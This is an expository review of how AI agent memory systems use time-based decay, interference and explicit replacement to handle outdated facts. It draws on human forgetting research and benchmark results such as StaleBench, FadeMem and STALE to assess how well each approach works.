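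Sleep offers a better comparison because hours pass while people take in little new information. In a 1924 study, Jenkins and Dallenbach found that people recalled more after sleeping than after staying awake for the same time, with delays of up to eight hours. Elapsed time therefore can't fully explain forgetting, but the result doesn't prove that interference explains the rest. Murre and Dros conclude from later experiments that sleep also strengthens memories in ways that a lack of interference alone can't explain.

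Interference could produce the slowing forgetting curve without any decay over time. In the simplest version of the model by Georgiou, Katkov and Tsodyks, each new memory has a random strength and erases all weaker ones. A memory then survives n later arrivals only if it is the strongest of the n + 1 memories, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). A new memory has a 50 percent chance of surviving the next arrival, but one that has already survived 99 has a 99 percent chance, because it is probably very strong. The calculation doesn't depend on elapsed time, so old memories stay if no new ones arrive.

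Interference can also block a memory without erasing it. A reminder helps less when it is linked to more memories, so "Where does Lena work?" is harder to answer if she has mentioned five firms than if she has mentioned one. Rivera-Lares and colleagues suggest that memories erode steadily over time and that interference adds to the forgetting. This is a cautious reading of the evidence, but their own experiments didn't test it.

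Suppose Lena doesn't use her assistant during a three-week holiday. With a stability of one day, MemoryBank's formula reduces an entry to less than a millionth of its weight by the time she returns, though nothing has happened that could make it less useful. If forgetting depends on interference rather than time, the entry should be as easy to find as before.

### Forgetting what is unlikely to be needed

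Anderson and Schooler asked why forgetting has this shape. They argued that a memory system can't keep everything within easy reach, because searching takes effort. It does best by making each memory available in proportion to its need probability, the chance that the person will need it now. The search should stop if the effort of retrieving a memory exceeds that memory's need probability times the benefit of finding it.

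Anderson and Schooler couldn't record everything that people need to remember, so they used three substitutes: two years of *New York Times* headlines, a collection of what adults had said to children, and the e-mail that Anderson had received over almost five years. They chose headlines because a reader who sees "Qaddafi" has to recall who he is. For each word in the headlines, they counted how often and how recently it had appeared in a 100-day period, then checked whether it appeared on day 101.

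A word that had appeared on 20 of the 100 days had about a 20 percent chance of appearing on the next. In the other two sources the chance was also proportional to past use, though somewhat lower. When the time since a word last appeared was ten times as long, the odds of its appearing in a headline fell to about a fifth. This is a power function with an exponent of −0.73, and the exponents for the other two sources were −0.77 and −0.83. An exponential function didn't fit any of the three. Words that had appeared exactly twice showed a counterpart of the spacing effect. If both appearances were close together and long past, the word was less likely to return than if they had been spread out, as one would expect of a topic that was briefly in fashion.

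Human memory therefore resembles a reasonable forecast of what will come up again. Anderson and Schooler believe it has this shape because the environment does, but they concede the match could be an accident. The exponents differ a great deal, at −0.126 for Ebbinghaus's memory and −0.73 for the headlines. Their theory includes further assumptions that allow for a difference, so the main evidence is the match in general shape.

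To describe how repeated encounters combine, they proposed that each one leaves its own trace, which fades as a power function:

total strength = A × (t₁^(−d₁) + t₂^(−d₂) + …)

Here A is a scale factor, each t is the time since one encounter, and each d is the rate at which the memory trace from that encounter fades. A trace fades faster if it formed soon after the previous one. This reproduces the spacing effect, unlike resetting a single clock and adding 1 to S.

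Information can be needed without being true, though. A rumour that appears in the headlines every day has a high need probability, because readers have to know what it refers to whether or not they believe it. By this measure, a memory that keeps the rumour easy to retrieve is working well. The theory explains why recency and frequency are good predictors of what someone will look for, but it gives no reason to expect them to identify what is correct.

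### Three predictions for agents

The human findings and the formulas suggest three things to look for in agents, but these are inferences, and a real agent could depart from them.

**Old entries will persist longer than a single exponential implies.** This should happen even in stores that use exponentials, if their entries have different stabilities. Suppose half the entries in a store have a stability of one day and half have a stability of 30 days. Average retention after one day is 67 percent. A single exponential fitted to that figure gives 0.0005 percent retention after 30 days, but the store's actual formulas give 18 percent. Extrapolating from an early test would therefore greatly overstate how much the store forgets. The prediction doesn't apply to stores whose entries all have the same stability and are never reinforced.

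**Using an entry protects it from being forgotten, whether or not it is true.** In people, there is good evidence that repetition strengthens a memory, but it is less clear that repetition slows forgetting. Agent designers have usually written both effects into their rules. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts MemoryBank's rule, so every retrieval strengthens an entry, with no check on whether the entry was correct or helped with the answer. The system's tests did not simulate the passage of time, so they provide no evidence about the rule's effects.

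**Where a store ranks its entries and deletes none, competition from new entries will matter more than elapsed time.** If all entries have the same stability, a month without activity multiplies every retention value by the same factor, so their order by retention doesn't change. An entry loses its place when a newer one arrives or the agent reinforces another entry. When the program adds recency to relevance, as FinMem does, an inactive period can even help old entries. With a stability of 14 days, the recency scores of a one-day-old and a ten-day-old entry differ by 0.44. After 30 days without activity, they differ by only 0.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on relevance. The simulated town is an exception because its program rescales recency each time it ranks entries.

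In stores that delete entries below a threshold, however, time alone can remove an entry. To find out whether the delay or the number of new entries on the same topic matters more in a given agent, one could vary each while holding the other constant.

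## Does fading by age remove outdated facts?

An entry's age is only a good sign that it is outdated if facts of that kind change at a roughly known rate. Last month's blood-pressure reading is probably wrong by now, but a blood type recorded ten years ago is still right. A store that fades both at the same rate will either keep the reading too long or lose the blood type too soon.

Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, illustrates this with a melanoma patient who has six entries in a medical store. Three are blood-pressure readings from days 100, 104 and 108. One is a genetic mutation that a test found on day 50. The other two are treatments, one begun on day 80 and the other on day 200, when it replaced the first. On day 210 a doctor asks for the patient's current status. The program multiplies each entry's similarity to the question by its freshness, e^(−age/τ), where τ is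 the entry's shelf life, another name for stability. Karhade compares a shelf life of 90 days for everything with a separate one for each type of fact:

| Entry | Age in days | Similarity | Score with 90 days for all | Own shelf life in days | Score with own shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current treatment | 10 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 98 | 0.72 |
| Blood-pressure readings | 102 to 110 | 0.7 | about 0.22 | 4 | 0.00 |
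| Replaced treatment | 130 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 98 | 0.22 |
| Mutation | 160 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 3,847 | 0.48 |

If all facts have the same shelf life, blood-pressure readings more than three months old outrank a permanent mutation that matters for choosing treatment. Giving facts separate shelf lives moves the mutation to second place and removes the readings from the ranking.

But separate shelf lives don't help with the treatment that the doctors have stopped, and its score even rises slightly. Both treatments have the same shelf life, so changing it alters the gap between their scores, but the newer one always ranks higher. If the first treatment had begun on day 195, it would score 0.69 against 0.72 for its replacement, although it would be just as outdated. The short shelf life for blood pressure also suppresses the reading from day 108, which may be the best the doctor has because no later reading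 has replaced it.

### Measuring how long facts last

Karhade estimated shelf lives from data, including 11,157 facts taken from the revisions of 107 Wikipedia articles. A fact counted as replaced when the text in a later revision differed enough in meaning, as measured by embeddings. The median lifetime was 43 days for an article's opening sentence, 93 days for section summaries, about ten years for fields in the summary box and about 20 years for categories. Editors often reword sentences that are still true, so the shorter lifetimes partly reflect editing habits.

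The lifetimes also didn't fit an exponential. Karhade fitted a more general curve for the share of facts that are still current after t days:

share still current = e^(−(t/τ)^κ)

This curve has the same form as the one in *FadeMem*. If κ is below 1, a fact's risk of replacement falls as it ages. Karhade fitted the curve to six groups of Wikipedia facts and ten groups from 1,163 simulated patient records, and κ was below 1 in all six Wikipedia groups and nine of the patient groups. For the main text of Wikipedia articles, κ was 0.33, which means a fact that has lasted ten days is about 22 times as likely to be replaced the next day as one that has lasted 1,000 days.

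As with human forgetting, a mixture of different constant rates could produce this pattern. Either way, an exponential decay curve that fits young facts will mark old ones as outdated too early.

However, giving each kind of fact its own shelf life did little to improve retrieval over no fading at all. Karhade generated an artificial store of 118,247 facts of four kinds and asked 200 questions at random times. The main score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the top five results ranked facts that were still current. No fading scored highest, at 0.274, while one rate for all facts scored 0.015. A shelf life for each kind scored 0.241, and further adjustments for the setting and the individual raised this to 0.260. A shelf life for each kind did slightly better than no fading on the share of current facts in the top ten results, with 26.6 percent against 24.8 percent.

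The collapse under uniform fading is probably due in part to how the program combines the scores. When it multiplies similarity by freshness, a note with freshness near zero scores near zero even if it is a perfect match. FinMem adds its scores, so an old note keeps its points for relevance.

### Why similarity and age are not enough

In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) sort a personal assistant's memories into eleven categories with different half-lives. Identity facts, such as the user's employer, have a half-life of 19 days, preferences 6 days, and logistics, such as flight times, 4 days. Mullick and Tüzün set these values by hand so that the categories would rank sensibly against each other. People usually keep a job far longer than 19 days, so the half-lives are not estimates of how often such facts change.

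The system relies on explicit rules rather than decay to retire outdated facts. When a new fact clearly contradicts an old one about the same attribute, the system marks the old one inactive. Appointments expire after their date.

Mullick and Tüzün also prove that no rule based only on similarity and age can reliably distinguish current facts from replaced ones. Suppose Lena told her assistant in March that she worked at Brandt, and in September that she worked at another firm. She may have changed jobs, or she may have taken a second job and kept the first. The two entries can have the same ages and the same similarity to a question about where she works in both cases, so the rule must rank them the same way. But the Brandt entry is outdated only if she changed jobs, so the rule fails in at least one case. A separate decay rate for each category wouldn't help, because both entries are about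 employment.

The proof shows that such a rule can't always be right, but it may still be right most of the time. If a new employer nearly always means the user has left the old one, ranking the newest entry first will usually work.

In a preregistered ablation on 516 questions, Mullick and Tüzün replaced all their category-based rules with three generic ones. The share of correct answers fell by 1.7 points (95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 6.0 to a gain of 2.7), and the share of made-up answers rose from 12.0 to 24.2 percent. Because the category-based rules also affect the search, this ablation doesn't isolate the effect of decay. In another ablation, Mullick and Tüzün report a gain of 6 points from category-specific decay, which is some evidence that it helps.

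### Ranking by decay weight

Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, measured what happens when a search takes decay into account. Their system, NMAFC, condenses each turn of a conversation into short facts and gives each fact a weight:

w = w₀ × e^(−λ × turns)

λ = λ₀ × e^(−0.15k)

Here "turns" is the number of conversation turns since the agent last retrieved the fact, and k is how often it has retrieved it. Another factor can protect facts closely linked to others, but Edogun and colleagues switched it off in all their tests. Because fading depends on turns rather than elapsed time, facts do not fade while Lena is on holiday.

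The base rate λ₀ depends on the type of fact. When the weight falls below 0.1, the fact leaves the working tier, which gives these lifetimes for a fact that the agent never retrieves:

| Type of fact | λ₀ | Turns in the working tier |
|---|---|---|
| Core anchor, such as who the user is | 0 | No limit |
| Active context | 0.05 | 46 |
| Ephemeral state | 0.69 | 4 |

Each retrieval restores a fact's weight to 1 and slows its later fading. After ten retrievals, an active-context fact lasts another 206 turns without use. A core anchor never fades, even if it becomes false. If the model classified Lena's employer as a core anchor, the Brandt entry would keep its full weight after she left. NMAFC has a separate step that marks replaced facts as invalid.

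A fact that leaves the working tier remains in an archive, which holds every fact the system has written. The program searches both tiers for every question. An earlier version searched the archive only when the working tier had no convincing match, but Edogun and colleagues removed that condition because it never had a useful effect. A faded fact can therefore still be retrieved, but it may rank lower, because the program combines up to five lists of search results and the fact no longer appears in the two from the working tier.

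The main experiment compared NMAFC with an ordinary search of the transcript on 1,985 LoCoMo questions about ten long artificial conversations. Both systems used the same model to answer every question. NMAFC got 63.4 percent right and the transcript search 61.4 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. NMAFC's largest lead, 25.5 points on questions about time, came from converting phrases such as "next month" into actual dates when storing a fact, not from decay.

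Edogun and colleagues tested decay separately by adding each fact's weight to its search score. This lowered "answer reachability" by 5.3 points, so they left the weight out of the ranking. They don't define "answer reachability", but it appears to mean how often the search finds a fact that contains the answer. They report no significance test for the drop.

The loss may be due to LoCoMo's questions, which Mullick and Tüzün point out don't test whether a system can tell current facts from outdated ones. One question asks when a speaker called Melanie painted a sunrise, and the answer stays the same however long ago that was. The 5.3 points were therefore lost on old facts that were still true, and the result might be different for a store full of outdated facts.

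Edogun and colleagues conclude that decay is useful for controlling what is stored, but not for ordering what is retrieved. Their result supports the claim about retrieval, at least for this kind of question, but they have no evidence for the claim about storage. They ran their ablations on existing stores and never built one without decay for comparison, so they couldn't detect any effect on what the system stores. Decay also controls only which facts stay in the working tier, because the archive keeps everything.

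### The scrub-jay memory

Western scrub jays hide both worms and peanuts. After a short delay they go back for the worms, but after a long one, when the worms will have rotted, they prefer the peanuts. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, modelled an agent memory on this behaviour. A language model estimates how perishable each new entry is (π, between 0 and 1) and how long it will be useful (τ). The entry's usefulness then falls with its age t:

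usefulness = V × e^(−π × t/τ)

V is the entry's starting value. Today's plan might have a π of 0.9 and a τ of one session, which gives a stability of 1.1 sessions. An occupation with a π of 0.05 and a τ of 100 sessions has a stability of 2,000 sessions.

Bhandari and colleagues tested the system on 1,320 artificial questions, asked after delays of up to 60 sessions. Some of the facts had expired by then. A second model judged whether each answer was factually correct and whether it treated the fact as current or expired correctly. Switching off decay changed these scores very little:

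| Measure, in percent | With decay | Without decay |
|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 39.8 | 39.1 |
| Correct about whether the fact was still current | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Both | 37.1 | 35.8 |

The second measure is a poor test of memory, because a control that picked entries at random scored 84.1 percent on it.

Decay made more difference to a measure that Bhandari and colleagues call the generalisation gap. It concerns delays of 8 to 12 sessions, which they held out when calibrating the systems, and compares accuracy there with accuracy at the delays on either side:

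gap = accuracy at 3–5 sessions + accuracy at 20–25 sessions − 2 × accuracy at 8–12 sessions

The gap was +10.8 points with decay and +1.9 without it. Bhandari and colleagues interpret a positive gap as meaning that the system handles the held-out delay well, but their formula implies the opposite. If accuracy were 40 percent on either side and 30 percent at the held-out delay, the gap would be +20. They describe a smooth curve for the full system and dips for its competitors, so the mistake may be only in the sign of the printed formula.

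Even if their interpretation is right, a high value doesn't mean the agent gives fewer outdated answers. The random control scored +7.1, and a model with no memory scored +18.1. The measure is also imprecise, because only 240 questions used the held-out delay. If those questions were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 7.5 points. Bhandari and colleagues ran the test with a single random seed.

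The best evidence for decay in this study concerns short-lived facts, such as where someone is today. After 20 to 25 sessions, the system correctly handled 78 percent of questions about these facts with decay and 67 percent without it, a difference of seven questions out of 60. After 40 to 60 sessions, the difference was one question.

On another benchmark, in which later statements replace earlier ones, the system scored 7.6 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, while an ordinary search by meaning scored 22.4. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the low score to decay suppressing entries that the task required. The cause is uncertain, though, because they didn't repeat this test without decay, and Mem0, another memory system, scored only 1.7.

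### FadeMem's layers and conflict resolution

*FadeMem* combines decay with a direct check for contradictions. An entry of the lowest importance has a half-life of about 5 days in the short-term layer and 11 in the long-term layer. Importance depends on the entry's relevance to recent conversation, how often the agent uses it and how new it is. The program moves an entry to the long-term layer when its importance reaches 0.7 and back when its importance falls below 0.3. It deletes entries that have become too weak or have gone unused for too long.

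GPT-4o-mini, a now outdated model, compares each new entry with similar ones already in the store. If the new entry contradicts an older one, the program weakens the older one. The reduction grows with the time between their dates, up to a limit. This suits a fact that changed after several months, but if a user corrects a mistake on the same day, the wrong entry keeps nearly all its strength.

After 30 days of simulated use, FadeMem retained 82.1 percent of critical facts with 55 percent of the storage, while Mem0 retained 78.4 percent with 100 percent of the storage. The 45 percent saving comes from both deleting weak entries and merging related ones. *FadeMem* doesn't report how much each contributed or how many of the removed entries were outdated.

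In a test with 4,075 planned conflicts, *FadeMem* measured how often the memory was factually consistent afterwards. The comparison included a store that simply dropped its oldest entries when it ran out of room:

| Consistent afterwards, in percent | FadeMem | Mem0 | Dropping the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an update to a fact | 86.5 | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| After a contradiction | 78.0 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

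Of the three systems, the one that drops its oldest entries comes closest to a rule based on age alone, and it did worst. But the systems also differ in many other ways.

The ablations don't isolate decay either, because no version removed only decay. On LoCoMo questions that require several facts, the full system had an F1 of 29.4. This fell to 22.9 without conflict resolution, 19.5 without the two layers and 13.6 without merging. The version without conflict resolution still faded its entries, but its LoCoMo score doesn't show how often it gave outdated answers. All three reduced versions did worse than an ordinary retrieval system, which scored 25.8. The parts seem to depend on each other, so the size of each drop doesn't reliably show how much that part contributes.

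### Decay without other mechanisms

Deleting faded entries may do little harm to the accuracy of answers. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, scored 27,021 entries by how recently and how often the agent had used them, how many links they had to other entries, and their age. They then deleted the lowest-scoring 9.8 percent. A model judged 30.0 percent of answers to 500 questions correct before the deletion and 28.4 percent after it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6. They didn't compare this with deleting the same number of entries at random, so it is unclear whether their scoring rule works better than random deletion. They also don't report whether outdated answers became less common.

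In a separate experiment, Rusu and colleagues' system answered 51.3 percent of questions about changed facts correctly, while a plain search got 59.0 percent. They examined the failures and found that the rule for resolving conflicts sometimes kept the earlier value. They suggest letting the latest value overwrite the earlier one, which requires the system to recognise that both describe the same fact.

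The strongest evidence that decay helps comes from ranking. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found that favouring recent entries cut the share of questions with an outdated top result from 53 to 20 percent. However, the top five results still contained both the old and new versions of the fact for 94 percent of questions. Decay can therefore rank a newer version above an older one, but it doesn't keep the older one out of the prompt.

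Decay is more distinctively useful for facts that expire without a replacement, such as a hotel room number after a trip. No new entry contradicts the old one, so a check for contradictions would miss it. An expiry date would solve the problem if the agent knew it when it stored the entry. Otherwise, age may be the only clue. So far, the evidence that decay helps in such cases is little more than the seven extra questions in the scrub-jay test.

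## What happens when the old fact and the new one are both retrieved?

Decay keeps an entry out of the prompt only if enough other entries then rank above it. Suppose Lena's assistant retrieves five entries per question, and its store holds two entries about her employer and hundreds about trains, restaurants and meetings. When she asks about her employer's expense rules, decay may move the old Brandt entry from first place to second, but the entries on other topics are so much less relevant that they may still rank below it. If so, both employer entries reach the prompt, and the model has to choose between them.

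### A test with facts that really changed

Murshed built StaleBench from 892 facts in Wikidata, a public database, that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. They include athletes' teams, people's employers and heads of government. The store receives one sentence for each version of a fact, in date order, so it might hold "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". The test question, which team Sagan plays for now, mentions neither team, so both sentences match it about equally well. Wikidata's dates determine the correct answer. The results below come from 468 facts that Murshed did not use for tuning.

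A search by similarity alone put the current version first for 46 percent of questions. A timestamp rule, which takes the two most similar entries and puts the newer one first, raised this to 93 percent. The rule was right for 97 percent of facts with two values, but only 53 percent of facts with three or more, where the current value may not be among the two most similar entries. The rule also needs correct dates. When Murshed shuffled the dates among the entries, its score fell to 48 percent, about the same as with no rule. Shuffling also lowered the score of recency weighting, the method closest to decay, from 78 to 45 percent.

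Murshed then gave each system's top five entries to two readers, Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, and the newer GLM-4.6. The table shows percentages of questions:

| System | Current version first | Old and new both in top five | Qwen correct, no dates | GLM correct, no dates | Qwen correct, dates shown | GLM correct, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
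| Timestamp rule | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Match by name, keep every version | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Match by name, keep only the latest | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

The last two systems both identify the subject of the question and rank the entries on that subject by date. They returned the same first entry for all 468 questions and differed only in the entries below it, because one keeps every version and the other overwrites the old version when a new one arrives. Without dates in the prompt, keeping the old versions lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 points and GLM's by 29.5 points. Each drop is between one model's scores on the two systems, so differences between the models can't explain it.

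Qwen did worse with the timestamp rule than with a plain search, although the rule put the current version first twice as often. Qwen may have favoured whichever version came last. When Murshed reversed the order of the entries, the rule raised Qwen's score by 13.9 points instead of lowering it by 22.9.

These gaps arise partly because the text alone doesn't show which fact is newer, as with two contradictory, undated sentences about Sagan's team. When the program printed the year beside each entry, the gap between the paired systems vanished for Qwen and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM. Printing dates therefore solves most of the problem in this test, provided the stored dates are correct. Murshed didn't test recency weighting with a reader, but that method would probably need printed dates too, because it nearly always leaves both versions in the top five.

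### Choosing the old version when the order is clear

Models sometimes pick the outdated fact even when the prompt shows which fact is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) numbered the statements and told the model that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. For each of 74 questions, they built two prompts of four statements. One held the current fact and three unrelated statements, and the other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated fact.

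Qwen2.5-7B (another 2024 model) and Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly from the first prompt. From the second, Qwen2.5-7B got 44.6 percent right and Qwen3-14B got 87.8 percent. Across the two models, the swap turned 50 correct answers into wrong ones, all of which gave the outdated value. Prompt length can't explain the drop, which resembles interference between similar memories in people.

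Retrieving more entries to be safe can lower accuracy, because unrelated text makes it even harder to choose between the old fact and the new one. In another test, Poikarayil and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B either about four retrieved statements or about 34. The current statement was always included, but accuracy over 100 questions fell from 45 percent with the smaller set to 32 percent with the larger one. On the questions that also had an outdated version of the statement, accuracy fell from 26 to 12 percent.

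This study's main weakness is that the "new" facts are invented, while the outdated ones are often true in the real world. One sequence first names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and then replaces him with Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training, which could explain some of the drop. This would be less of a problem with a private fact such as Lena's employer.

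### Larger models and misleading dates

Qwen3-14B resisted the outdated fact better than Qwen2.5-7B, but it is larger and newer. To examine the effect of size, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) compared four Qwen3 models in *The Memory Trust Gap*, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each of 150 scenarios, the prompt contained the right value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar that puts a meeting in Room B, and an outdated value, such as Room A, from a stored note. The researchers then made the note look increasingly credible, mainly by giving it a later date.

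They also compared three ways of presenting a conflict: with no marks, with the date and source of each item, and with the outdated item removed. All figures are percentages:

| Parameters | Followed a plain old note | Followed the most credible-looking note | Correct with no marks | Correct with dates and sources | Correct with old item removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19 | 63 | 49 | 79 | 95 |
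| 1.7 billion | 0 | 72 | 43 | 72 | 100 |
| 4 billion | 0 | 93 | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 100 | 41 | 95 | 100 |

Larger models were better at ignoring a plain outdated note, but they were also easier to mislead with a false date. When the note was dated later than the correct value, the share of answers that followed it rose by 26 points in the smallest model and 56 in the largest, averaged over the other features that Hu and Ramachandran varied. A difference of one day was enough. This is plausibly because larger models read dates more accurately and so rely on them more, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Three Llama models showed a similar pattern, with a small effect of dates at 1 billion parameters and large ones at 3 and 8 billion. All of these models are small, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

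MemoryBank and the simulated town restart an entry's clock whenever the agent retrieves it. If a program prints the date of the last retrieval instead of the date the agent learned the fact, the Brandt entry could look newer than the entry about Lena's new job. This is an inference from the formulas, but it suggests that a store needs to keep both dates.

### Changes that the user only implies

In all these tests, the new fact openly contradicts the old one, but people often leave the contradiction unstated. A user who cycles to work every day might later mention a broken leg and say nothing about cycling. Every scenario in *STALE* is of this kind and comes with three questions. One asks whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the old fact still holds, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third simply asks for a commuting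 plan.

The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro (released by Google in February 2026), read the whole conversation and got 55.2 percent right overall. When the new remark concerned the same attribute as the old one, such as a new lease in another city, it passed 92 percent of the direct questions, 71 percent of the neutral requests and 30 percent of the requests with a false assumption. When it had to work out the change through a consequence, as with the broken leg, it scored 69, 55 and 14 percent on the same three types.

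Most of the memory systems did far worse, though they all used the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini. The best existing one, LightMem, retrieved the new remark for 77.5 percent of the direct questions and the questions with a false assumption. Even when it retrieved the new remark, it failed 99 percent of the questions with a false assumption. The trouble began when it stored the remark. Its search at that point found the old entry in 60.5 percent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those entries as needing an update.

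Decay might help a little, because the cycling entry is older than the one about the leg. But both are likely to reach the prompt if the user asks about commuting. Once the leg heals, the older entry may again be the more accurate one.

### Conclusions younger than the fact behind them

Agents also store conclusions drawn from their entries. Suppose that in March the assistant notes that Lena works at Brandt, and in August it works out from Brandt's travel policy that she can claim first-class train fares. She changes jobs in September. By October the note might be 210 days old and the conclusion 60 days old. With a stability of 90 days for both, the note's weight has fallen to 10 percent but the conclusion's is still 51 percent, although both are equally outdated. A conclusion can't be older than the fact it is based on, so a rule based on age tends to fade the conclusion last. If the conclusion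 doesn't mention Brandt, a search for entries that contradict her new job could also miss it.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from outdated conclusions in a simulated supply chain. In each of 50 runs, an agent received 24 facts about invented companies and ports, six of them wrong, and stored yes-or-no conclusions that combined several facts. The program corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. The agent then answered 462 questions for which an outdated conclusion was still in memory. It got 90.7 percent right with that conclusion left in place, 99.6 percent with it removed, and 99.1 percent with it replaced by an unrelated conclusion of the same length. The harm therefore came from the outdated conclusion's content, not from the extra text.

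Those facts were wrong from the start, but Chae and colleagues also tested facts that changed, using questions that need several lookups. In 38 cases, the agent stored an intermediate answer that an update then made wrong. Compared with never storing intermediate answers, keeping the outdated one cut accuracy from 92.1 to 55.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 97.4 to 76.3 percent for a DeepSeek model. The later fact was the one that holds in the real world, so the models' knowledge from training favoured the right answer and can't explain why they followed the outdated entries. In another 24 cases, the update left the stored answer valid, and keeping it did no harm.

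Deleting everything that rests on a corrected fact may remove much that is still true. "At least one of the two suppliers is on time" is still true after a correction about one supplier if the other is punctual. In the supply chain, only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact became wrong. Chae and colleagues had a model record which entries supported each conclusion. With the longest chains of reasoning, following these records led to only half of the downstream conclusions, but to at least 95 percent of the wrong ones. The same number of links chosen at random led to about two-thirds of the wrong ones. On these short tasks, however, one model used about 100,000 tokens per run to record the links and saved only about 2,500 in repairs.

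The agent must also act on the links. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a conclusion's link to its source stays correct even after a newer record replaces that source. An accurate link therefore doesn't show that an entry is still valid unless something checks the source again.

### Marking the old fact as replaced

Explicit replacement marks an old entry as invalid when a new entry on the same fact arrives. The program can delete the old entry or keep it only for questions about the past. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that decay is the wrong operation for facts, because a research finding should be displaced only by a better finding, not by the passage of time. This argument is convincing for facts that are later replaced, but less so for facts that expire without a replacement. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) finds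 that an old memory can influence an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one, and likewise concludes that updates require more than recency.

Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, sort facts into slots defined by subject, relation and scope. When Lena changes jobs, her new employer replaces the old one in the employment slot. The old entry stays in an archive, where the agent can still find it if asked about her previous job. An older entry giving the new employer's city stays available because it is in a different slot, though a rule based on recency might discard it.

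With GPT-5.6 Luna, this system answered 93.6 percent of 78 questions about updated facts correctly. When Li and Li left replaced facts active, the score fell to 60.3 percent. That change may also have affected what else the system extracted, so the replaced facts might not account for the whole drop. The system also takes a lot of computation to run, because a model rereads the stored history for each question.

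StaleBench allows a more direct comparison between fading and overwriting. Recency weighting ranked the current version first for 78 percent of questions, and overwriting entries with the same subject name did so for 97 percent. With overwriting, the old and new versions never appeared together in the top five. Overwriting also leaves old facts unchanged when no newer version exists. In Edogun and colleagues' test, decay in the ranking made such facts harder to find.

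Memory systems also need to check whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a system that does this, marks replaced entries, and passes the change on to entries that depend on them. It answered 99 percent of 300 questions correctly, while a search weighted by recency got 78 percent. Without the question check, the system got only 83 percent, so most of its lead came from that check. Passing changes on to dependent entries cut errors from 11 to 3, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the benchmark supplied the links between entries, so the system did not have to find them.

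CUPMem, a prototype described in *STALE*, combines the same two measures. It looks for entries that a new remark makes invalid, including indirectly, and blocks questions from reviving them. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 68.0 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for the model alone. It was still weak on neutral requests such as the commuting plan, passing 32 percent when the change was direct and 43 percent when it was indirect.

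### How replacement goes wrong

Replacement works only if the program recognises that two entries describe the same fact. StaleBench normally repeats the subject's full name in every sentence, which makes this easy. Murshed also ran a version in which later sentences use a short form where one exists, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The table shows how often each method put the current version first, in percent:

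| How the program finds the entry to replace | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| GLM-4.6 decides | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Approximate spelling match | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| List of names and their short forms | 97.2 | 77.6 |
| Perfect recognition | 97.9 | 82.7 |
| No replacement, timestamp rule only | 92.5 | 73.7 |

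With short forms, the timestamp rule beat every replacement method except the one with a full list of short forms and perfect recognition. The language model's usual error was to treat two versions of one fact as unrelated, which left both in the store. It rarely confused different facts.

A feature for replacing old facts may also fail to run. Murshed tested 150 facts on Mem0 and on Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep. An older release of Mem0 made 149 updates, but a newer one added entries without updating any. Qwen's accuracy fell less sharply, from 72 percent with the older release to 63 percent with the newer one. Graphiti marked 157 entries as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. Ranking the valid entries first raised Qwen's accuracy from 59 to 89 percent.

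Overwriting can also replace a current fact with an outdated one. This happens when an old report arrives late and the program keeps whichever entry arrived last. When Murshed made this happen to a quarter of the facts, the exact-match method's score fell from 97 to 73 percent. The reader then sees only the outdated entry, with no contradiction that might raise doubts. Overwriting only when the incoming entry has a later date prevents this error, but that method scored just 49 percent when the dates were scrambled.

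Replacement also works less well for facts that can have several correct values at once, such as when someone has two jobs. In another StaleBench test that included such facts, a store with one slot per fact kept 89 percent of the simultaneously valid values, while recency weighting, which deletes nothing, kept 94 percent.

A memory system can lose a fact that is still true if it files the fact in the wrong slot. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, tested memory systems on the simulated lives of fictional users. One system filed a user's permanent allergy under current state of health, so when the user caught a cold, the replacement rule worked as designed and overwrote the allergy.

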